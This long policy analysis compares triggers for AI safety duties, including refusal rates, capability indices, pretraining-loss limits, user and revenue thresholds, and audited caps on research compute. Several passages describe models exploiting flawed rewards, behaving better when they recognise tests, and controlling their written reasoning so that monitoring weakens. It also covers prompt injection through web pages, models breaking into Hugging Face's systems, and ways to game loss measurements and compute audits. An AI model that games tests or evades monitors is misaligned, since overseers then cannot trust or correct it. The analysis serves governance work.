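An average refusal rate can make safeguards look better than they are, because safeguards have to work consistently. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, if ten attempts were independent, the chance of at least one getting past the refusals would be about 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has separate filters behind the refusals, so the true risk could be much lower. But a duty to "refuse 90% of harmful requests" would give less protection than it appears to.

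### What is a point worth?

A capability index combines many tests into one number. This reduces the problem of saturation, because newer and harder tests can take over from old ones on the same scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

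Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three from a large table of models and benchmarks. This works even if different models took different tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

The table shows what the formula gives for two invented benchmarks, with difficulties of 150 and 120 and *a* set to 0.1.

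| Model's index | Score on the harder benchmark | Score on the easier benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 27% | 88% |
| 150 | 50% | 95% |
| 160 | 73% | 98% |

Ten points on the scale can therefore mean 23 percentage points on one test and three on another. The scale is also arbitrary. Epoch AI set it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. A point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models and doesn't correspond to any amount of harm.

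An index of general capability can also miss the dangers of a specialised model. A biological model such as Evo 2 can't take most of the tests, so it would have no meaningful score. The score also depends on which benchmarks are used. A developer that calculates the index from its own internal tests may get a higher score than Epoch AI would, particularly if it has used those tests to improve its models.

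METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, human working time. METR gives models a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes a skilled person. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The model itself may take far less time than the person.

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a time horizon of almost exactly 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, so these two figures are enough to calculate the horizon at other success rates. Extending the curve to 95% gives a horizon of about five minutes. "A time horizon of eight hours" is therefore not a usable trigger until the parties agree on a success rate.

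The method also needs longer tasks as models improve, and somebody has to pay skilled people to do them for comparison. According to the title of a METR report, abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

Neither measure shows at what point a model becomes dangerous. A regulator could model how the ability to complete 12-hour software tasks might contribute to a cyberattack, which is roughly how Koessler and colleagues would set a capability threshold. But two regulators with different views of the danger would get different answers. They could argue over whether to set the threshold at 160 or 170 points, much as they would over 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP.

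### Who does the measuring?

Developers run most tests on their own models, and outsiders can study an unreleased model only on terms the developer accepts. Those terms changed in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and then OpenAI announced that outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said METR staff would get access similar to an employee's and would publish their results.

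In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of models). It gave the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the new arrangements with two earlier ones, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

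| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study of several companies, early 2026 | The best internal models, with their raw reasoning, and much non-public information | Each company approved what non-public information METR could disclose |
| METR's review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, published October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part |
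| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Similar to an employee's, for six people | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Within a scope agreed with each | They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised the loss of the veto, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasised the power to redact. The power to redact has mattered more so far. Anthropic did not veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact anything from it. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in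 its first study under the wider access. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

This is probably hard to avoid, because evaluators who see more of a company's secrets have more that they can't publish. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and list much of what it had to leave out. A reader who trusts METR learns a good deal from that, but a rival government learns less because it can't examine the evidence. Contract theorists would call these facts observable to METR but not verifiable.

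Evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate. Anthropic wants them to hold no shares in those companies and to be financially and operationally independent of them. But AI companies supply METR with model access and tokens, and evaluators can hardly test unreleased models without the developer's cooperation. A government body such as AISI gets its money and authority from outside the companies, but it would still need legal powers to test a model if the developer refused.

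### Would a sceptic and a worried party read a result alike?

METR and Anthropic agreed about the danger but interpreted some of the same evidence differently. Part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the risk from AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In its wider study of the company, METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations.

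METR and Anthropic had disagreed before about what evidence could show. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

There is less room for dispute about Zero Energy, where GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The median attack cost $168 and needed no human help, although no defenders were on duty and a setup error had helped the models. If the forecasting studies are a guide, neither sceptics nor worried readers will change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe much because of these results.

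They could still agree that a duty had begun if they had based the trigger on the test, for example "the model completes Zero Energy in at least half of ten runs, with safeguards off and up to $1,000 of computing per run". On AISI's results, both Astra models would almost certainly meet that condition and GPT-5.6 Sol would not. OpenAI's phrase "hardened targets" doesn't settle the question, because a sceptic can always say that a network without defenders isn't hardened.

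The parties would then have their argument over which test to use. The sceptic would want a cyber range with a security team actively defending it, and the worried party would object that a model able to pass that test is already too dangerous to be without safeguards. They would have to settle the question again each time a test stopped being useful and needed replacing. Two governments can leave a compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP for years, even if it becomes less useful, but they may need to negotiate a new hacking test every few months.

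## Can AI companies set limits by how well a model predicts text?

Pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text, stays useful as a measure for longer than a hacking test does. No model predicts new text perfectly, so a better one can always get a slightly lower score. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that rival companies use loss to set limits that none of them would cross until they were better at monitoring AI. Anthropic replied in December with its own figures and argued that loss should not be the only measure. The figures support this argument. Loss reflects improvements in pretraining methods, which a count of compute does not, but it doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, and a developer can easily make it look worse.

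### OpenAI's proposal

*Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) reports that limits on how capable a model may be were already a major topic of conversation at an October conference of AI executives, officials and nonprofit leaders. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit of this kind in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Companies almost never publish their models' pretraining loss, but he included it for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5.

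Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from training models to predict text better. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he expects further transformative abilities once prediction loss falls to about 0.68–0.7, though he does not know what they will be. OpenAI's best public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model had a loss of 0.732.

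Developers would therefore commit to common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want to limit AI's abilities relative to people's. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company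 that broke it.

The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones.

### From probabilities to perplexity

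To measure loss, a developer gives the model a text it has not seen in training and records the probability the model assigns to each correct next token. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, the developer takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Suppose a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%. The negative logarithms are 0.105, 0.693 and 1.609, and their average is 0.80. Perplexity is the exponential of that average:

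perplexity = e^loss

Here the perplexity is e^0.80, or about 2.2, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is why OpenAI calls it log-perplexity. The table converts some of OpenAI's published values.

| | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40.5% |
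| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 41.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 46.7% |
| Unreleased OpenAI model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48.1% |
| Top of Pachocki's range | 0.70 | 2.01 | 49.7% |
| Bottom of Pachocki's range | 0.68 | 1.97 | 50.7% |

These losses are all far below the 1.8 that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts at 10^26 FLOP. Much of the difference probably comes from the test text, because OpenAI used code from its own codebase, and code is usually more predictable than prose. A limit of 0.70 is therefore meaningful only if the parties specify the test text.

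Companies also have to agree on the unit, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of the probabilities each assigns to its tokens add up to 1,000. If one model splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look much closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff replied that they had not proposed a specific rule and that the adjustment was easy. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct for the difference.

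Anthropic's figures fall from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. They look far lower than OpenAI's, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company used its own text and units. Only the shapes of the two curves can be compared.

A shared text would solve this, but choosing one is harder than choosing a unit. Performance on one kind of text may not carry over to others, which is why Smith, Richardson and Dodge (2023) built a benchmark that measures perplexity on 546 kinds of English and code. The text also has to be new to every model. If the parties publish it, developers can train on it, and if they keep it secret, someone they all trust has to hold it. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its measurement without access to its private code and pretrained models.

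### Why OpenAI prefers loss to compute

Unlike a compute threshold, a loss limit accounts for better pretraining methods without anyone having to estimate how fast algorithms are improving. A compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses most of the Claude models released in 2026. Anthropic agrees with OpenAI on this point. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks loss is a much better guide to a model's abilities than training compute, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run.

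A developer also knows the loss before reinforcement learning begins, and can stop at that point. Because loss measures how well a model predicts text in general, it may fall sharply before anyone has thought of a test for the abilities that come with better prediction.

OpenAI's loss curve may be a warning of this sort. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI's released models keep improving at the new rate, they will reach a loss of 0.70 around April 2027.

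The acceleration may not be entirely real. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects it is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits using only a small amount of test text. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not account for that change.

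### Equal loss, unequal models

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which included Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and called loss an excellent research tool. But Kaplan thought a limit based on loss would miss the gains from reinforcement learning, be easy to manipulate and push companies towards riskier training.

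The best-supported problem with loss is that it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. The table compares OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
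| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The losses describe the pretrained models, before OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn o1 and o3 into reasoning models. From GPT-4o to o3, loss barely changed while the score rose by 22 points. On a benchmark like the invented ones in the discussion of capability indices, a gain of that size would take a model from 50% to 90%. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

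The same is true of Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their capability scores were 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Over longer periods, loss still falls as capability rises. By November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model had reached a loss of 0.225 and a capability score of 186.3.

Loss can also mislead about the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four capability measures, and the change seemed to come with the first reasoning models in 2024. Reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. OpenAI's loss curve showed almost none of this acceleration. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. 机器之心 reports that when loss started falling faster in 2026, METR found no comparable acceleration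 in the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the parties had chosen a loss limit in 2023 to match some level of capability, it would have been badly wrong by 2025.

### Making a model look worse

Companies have so far wanted a low loss. Under a limit, a developer close to the threshold would want a higher loss, and Kaplan thinks it could get one without weakening the finished model. The developer might change how quickly it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or use test text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't choose a model for its low loss, so the developer would give up almost nothing. But it could lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about the results.

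A developer could easily raise a model's loss without changing its answers. For example, it could train the model to put 10% of its probability on a token that never occurs, then filter that token out when people use the model. The probability of every correct token would fall by a tenth, which would add −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, to the loss. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss would rise from 0.761 to 0.866, only slightly better than GPT-4.5's. An auditor would quickly spot this crude trick, but might struggle to tell subtler ones from ordinary engineering choices.

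Even without manipulation, a less accurate model can have better perplexity than a more accurate one. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) found that when a model becomes more confident, its perplexity improves only if its accuracy also rises enough. A developer could therefore worsen a model's score by making it overconfident, without changing which token it ranks first.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler rated loss as hard to circumvent. That rating now looks too generous, although critics of OpenAI's proposal disagree about how serious the problem is. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could easily raise perplexity while barely reducing the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim accepts that a developer could easily sabotage a model's predictions on a known text, but thinks most plausible alternatives are even easier to manipulate.

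### Which kind of training is more dangerous?

If companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, perhaps on smaller and cheaper pretrained models. They could even add ordinary text prediction to the reinforcement learning stage, which would in effect continue pretraining.

Kaplan thinks this could make AI more dangerous. Reinforcement learning trains a model to get high scores, so if the developer designs the scoring badly, the model learns to exploit the mistake. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (tasks with a way of scoring attempts) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

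Anthropic also published the results of an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together, in which lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. Claude Haiku 5.5, which has the weakest pretrained model of the four, scored 3.19. Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, which has the strongest pretrained model, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests and may have behaved better for that reason. Anthropic could test the argument more directly by giving the same pretrained model different amounts of reinforcement learning.

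OpenAI worries more about pretraining. A model with a lower loss can do more work without writing out its reasoning, so people who read that reasoning learn less about what the model is doing. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that loss and the ability to work without written reasoning are strongly correlated. This justifies Pachocki's limit more specifically than general capability does, because falling loss makes the monitoring he wants to protect less effective.

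Kaplan accepts that the problem exists. Anthropic's own Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models could. But the models companies use as monitors also improve with better pretraining, and on balance Kaplan considers it riskier to limit pretraining but not reinforcement learning. OpenAI has evidence that one kind of monitoring gets worse, and Anthropic has evidence that badly designed rewards cause misbehaviour, but no published evidence shows which problem would do more harm under a limit.

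### How much would a limit slow progress?

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast models improve when their loss stays the same. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. For each one, he measured the loss of its pretrained model, adjusted for differences in tokens. He then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from this loss and the model's release date. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90).

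At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. Dividing one by the other gives

6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 52%

with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held under a limit, two years at a constant loss would still bring about 14 points of progress, compared with 27 points without the limit.

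Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might well be smaller, because the developers of these models were free to improve pretraining too. Under a limit, they would have moved money and researchers into post-training, and scores at a fixed loss would probably have risen faster. Open-weight developers can also train on the outputs of stronger closed models, so their progress may not reflect progress at the frontier. The sample is also small, with only 19 models that vary widely in size. When Ivanov used only one company's models, the estimate changed more, though 52% remained within the margin of error.

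The analysis is more useful for answering Ord's objection that OpenAI's test on code could exaggerate the progress of recent models, which train more on code. Ivanov calculated loss on three collections of text (web pages, code and a miscellaneous set), all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, and the choice of collection made little difference to the result. This makes the objection less worrying for open-weight models, but does not fully answer it for OpenAI's, because OpenAI's codebase is a single data set and single data sets agreed less consistently than the broader collections did.

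A limit also allows research to continue. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) repeats Anthropic's warning that companies could use the time to find better ways to train models, and might then jump well past the limit when it rose. Stein-Perlman makes a similar objection and would rather cap the compute available for AI research or delay the use of new models.

### Can rivals settle the measure first?

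The exchange made more progress than arguments about the probability of catastrophe usually do. Within two weeks, two rivals published figures they normally keep private, without either having to estimate the probability of a disaster. They could answer some questions with data, such as whether a model with a higher loss can be more capable. On 30 November, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative, and four days later Kaplan named several.

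Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of capability after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain. Anthropic had already proposed some of these in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

But part of the dispute is about risk, because a company's view of the danger affects what it wants to measure, even before anyone discusses a number. A company that mainly fears hidden reasoning has a good reason to limit loss, while one that mainly fears badly designed rewards has a good reason to measure what reinforcement learning produces. OpenAI and Anthropic also both say that AI development needs limits, and a company that doubted this would have less reason to accept either measure.

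The condition for lifting a limit raises the same difficulty. A loss of 0.69 is clearly below 0.70, but the companies would have to judge whether a new monitoring method was good enough to let them continue. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon know, how to get strong evidence of that.

The companies could avoid part of their disagreement by using both measures and applying a limit when a model passes either one. Reinforcement learning on a weak pretrained model would then count, and a company could not hide a capable model by artificially raising its loss. Haldane and Madouros wanted banks to meet two capital ratios for much the same reason. The outside evaluators that both companies have committed to embedding could take the measurements if they get access to both the pretrained and finished models.

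## Do users, revenue or research spending work as triggers?

Unlike loss and test scores, which describe the model itself, some triggers are based on how many people use the model, how much its developer earns, or how the developer uses its money and chips. Regulators in other industries already check figures like these, and the figures don't become saturated as benchmarks do. But these triggers can miss dangerous models, especially those a company keeps for its own use.

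### Users

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the criteria by which the European Commission can decide that a model below the compute threshold still poses systemic risk. One criterion is reach, and a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This presumption covers only that criterion, and the Commission also considers others, such as the model's size and abilities, before it designates the model.

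The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines, gives the number of users more weight. A service that averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, enters the strictest tier once the Commission designates it. It must then assess and reduce the systemic risks it creates and pay for an independent audit every year.

The number of users is a good guide to harm that spreads through ordinary use. Suppose a faulty update to an AI agent costs one in every thousand users $100. With 10,000 users the total loss is $1,000, and with 45 million it is $4.5 million. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a more serious case, in which hundreds of millions of people, companies and government agencies use a system that handles billions of dollars of commerce a day. An attacker who planted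 malicious instructions in web pages that the system's agents read could disrupt many businesses at once. This could happen even if the model itself had no dangerous capabilities, so a capability test could miss the danger.

The number of users is a much poorer guide to the risk of a single catastrophic misuse. If a model can help design a pathogen, one malicious group with access is enough, however many other users there are. More users make it more likely that one is malicious, but a determined attacker will look for the most useful model rather than the most popular one, and might steal or download it. The developer of a downloadable model may not know how many users it has.

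A developer also reaches 10,000 business customers only after releasing a model, which is too late to trigger a duty to test it before release. User thresholds are better suited to duties that continue after release, such as monitoring for faults.

### Revenue

Most requirements in California's frontier AI law apply only to large companies. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that these requirements cover developers that had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year and whose models exceed the compute threshold. Smaller developers of such models still have to publish basic information, such as a model's intended uses, but they don't have to publish a safety framework or send the state their assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

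Revenue is easy to check, and a revenue test spares universities and small companies that could not afford much paperwork. But a company can train a powerful model with investors' money before it sells anything. Performing 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100 chip-hours at 40% of peak speed, which would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. A start-up with that much funding and no sales could cross the compute threshold and avoid the heavier duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

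If a rule requires both tests, a model that fails either one is also not covered. Singer and Phillips-Robins give the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models were below the compute threshold in October 2025. Those models would not have been covered however much DeepSeek earned, even though US government testers had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

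### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would drop the model-based test and instead regulate frontier companies, of which they count five to ten in the United States. Their sample trigger is $1 billion spent on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned for the current one. A start-up with enough funding to meet that threshold would be covered even if it had no customers.

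Their main argument is that many of the dangers come from a company's activities as a whole. A foreign government might steal an important algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A company might also have one model that is a very capable agent but knows little about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has this knowledge. Together they could be more dangerous than either alone, and a rule based on individual models might not cover this.

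Regulating the company also makes it less important to decide what counts as a new model, which is difficult when developers constantly modify and combine old ones. A company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in its systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to banking, where products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. They also warn that if finding a dangerous ability triggers regulation, developers have a reason not to look for one.

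Three weeks earlier, in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) had judged generic developer-level thresholds undesirable. A generic threshold, such as the number of employees, measures a company's size, whatever its business, so it can miss a small company with a very capable model. Spending on AI research is a much more specific measure, so the two positions are closer than they seem. Their objection applies better to the revenue test that California adopted a few months later, since revenue can come from selling anything.

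A spending trigger that used Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition would require somebody to decide which research has the "express or foreseeable aim" of building models with broad, human-like reasoning. A company might also split its spending among several subsidiaries to avoid the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that such a split would be obvious in such a small industry. California's law similarly counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates together with the developer's own.

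Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried about dangerous abilities spreading to developers well behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer. Better algorithms make this more likely. If the cost of the research fell threefold a year, in line with some estimates for training compute, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $110 million in two years. They think the leading companies would still need special oversight, but that this oversight would no longer be enough.

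### Models with no customers

A model that a company uses only internally has no customers and earns no revenue directly, but it can still escape, be stolen or help to build a more capable successor. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

The number of users will be a misleading measure if companies don't release their strongest models, because the most dangerous models may then have the fewest users. A duty that begins at 10,000 customers would also give a company a reason not to release a model.

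The effect on research could be large. METR estimated that AI itself was responsible for 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research over the past year. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute as well. Tadepalli uses a model in which

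software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

where labour includes work done by AI. If AI doubles the effective amount of labour, progress speeds up by 46%. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress doubles. Even on the lower estimate, a model with no outside users can matter a great deal.

Rules that apply to developers narrow this gap. California requires large developers to cover internal use in their safety frameworks and to send the state reports on the risks of that use. But these requirements apply only to developers that meet the revenue and compute tests, so a company without much revenue could still use a powerful model internally without filing these reports.

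### Limiting the share of compute spent on research

Another approach is to measure how a company uses its compute. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has proposed limits on the share that companies use to make models more capable. In August 2026, it suggested that they use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable.

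Safety research can also improve a model's abilities, so a company might label ordinary research as safety work. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, with some exceptions. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then be sharing the improvements with its rivals. But companies might keep their best algorithms out of their safety experiments to protect them, which would make the research less useful. The paper suggests starting with a 5% minimum for safety research and raising it if the arrangement works.

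In November, the project followed this with Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), which describes how companies could log and disclose their use of compute. Each company would keep a database of everything its chips do. Each entry would record the chip-hours, the chip type, the time and who ran the work. Entries for research would also include the code and data, and entries for answers to users would include the model and whether the company later trains on the output.

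The company would measure its computing on different chips in a common unit, sort it into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. The table shows an invented company before and after a limit takes effect.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer output used in training | 66% | 20% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
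| Filters that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Cutting capabilities research from 66% to 20% of a company's compute would slow progress by less than the size of the cut suggests. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that the pace of research varies with the square root of the compute it gets. On that assumption, the cut would reduce the pace to about 55% of what it would otherwise have been. Gan's scenario also has total compute doubling every six months. After about ten months, the company would therefore be using as much compute for capabilities research as it did before the cut, even with the share still at 20%.

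In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this probably isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail of the plan.

#### What counts as capabilities research?

Dean and Larsen count any compute that helps make models more capable, even if the work also improves safety. This includes compute used for training, experimenting with algorithms, preparing data and using AI to help with any of these.

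There will be many borderline cases. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. They want a definition that experts can apply consistently even if they disagree about how useful a project is. Counting everything a company does would be simplest, but then the company could not use its remaining compute for safety research or for customers.

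#### What would a 6% audit error require?

Dean and Larsen say that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company reporting 20% for capabilities research might actually be using 26%, and on Gan's assumption its research would be about 14% faster than the auditor thought. If it means 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be 21.2%.

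In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) divides the auditor's job into confirming that the company is using the visible compute as it claims and making sure there is no other compute. A 6% error is plausible only if the auditor can do both. The auditor would have to know about chips the company rents or uses through a partner, and the logs would have to be hard to falsify. The auditor would also have to check that chips reported as idle are idle. Idle chips make up 7% of the total in the example, so an auditor who took the company's word for them could miss more than 6% from that category alone.

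A company could hide research in customer use too. Some customers have agreements under which the AI company doesn't keep their conversations, so the proposed database wouldn't include them. A company could also have its publicly available models do research and bring the results back into the company, or use another company's models to do this.

Classifying the work correctly may be even harder. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 projects that the company has labelled as non-capabilities work, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that compute were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only a fiftieth were mislabelled, the chance would fall to 45%. Readers would then have to recognise the project from the company's own description.

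#### Compute shares and disagreement about risk

A limit on the share of compute is a duty, so it still needs a trigger. Lifland and colleagues agree that strict limits should apply by the time AI can fully automate coding, but disagree about whether to impose them now. Their median forecasts for when AI will reach that point range from 2027 to 2030. IFP, a think tank, would move resources away from automated AI research only if the research passed a threshold based on an analysis of the risks. This approach could suit people who doubt the threshold is near, but they would have to agree on where it lies.

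Judging by Gan's model, the parties could agree on one part of the policy without agreeing about risk. The model compares taking compute for extra safety research from customers with taking it from capabilities research, to find which way customers lose less for the same reduction in risk. The answer is the same whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75% or 25%. It depends more on how much compute already goes to research. In the model's main scenario, capabilities research becomes the better source once its share passes about 64%.

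Gan cites one leading company's accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, as evidence that the compute for extra safety research should come from capabilities research. But that figure can include safety work and idle chips. In Dean and Larsen's example, 81% of compute is outside ordinary customer use, but only 66% goes to capabilities research, barely above Gan's dividing line. The parties would also disagree about how much compute to move. For the same loss of service to customers, extra safety research lowers the risk from 75% to 51% in one case and from 25% to 14% in the other.

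A delay on internal use might be easier for sceptics to accept. Lifland and colleagues suggest letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would do a company little harm if AI contributes little to research, as some sceptics expect, but would slow AI self-improvement a lot if it starts to happen quickly. The public could also get new models before the company used them in its own research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) later rate a compute cap as about as good or slightly better, because it slows progress immediately, and would ideally combine the two. The delay needs much the same audit as the cap, since a company could break either rule on chips the auditor doesn't know about.

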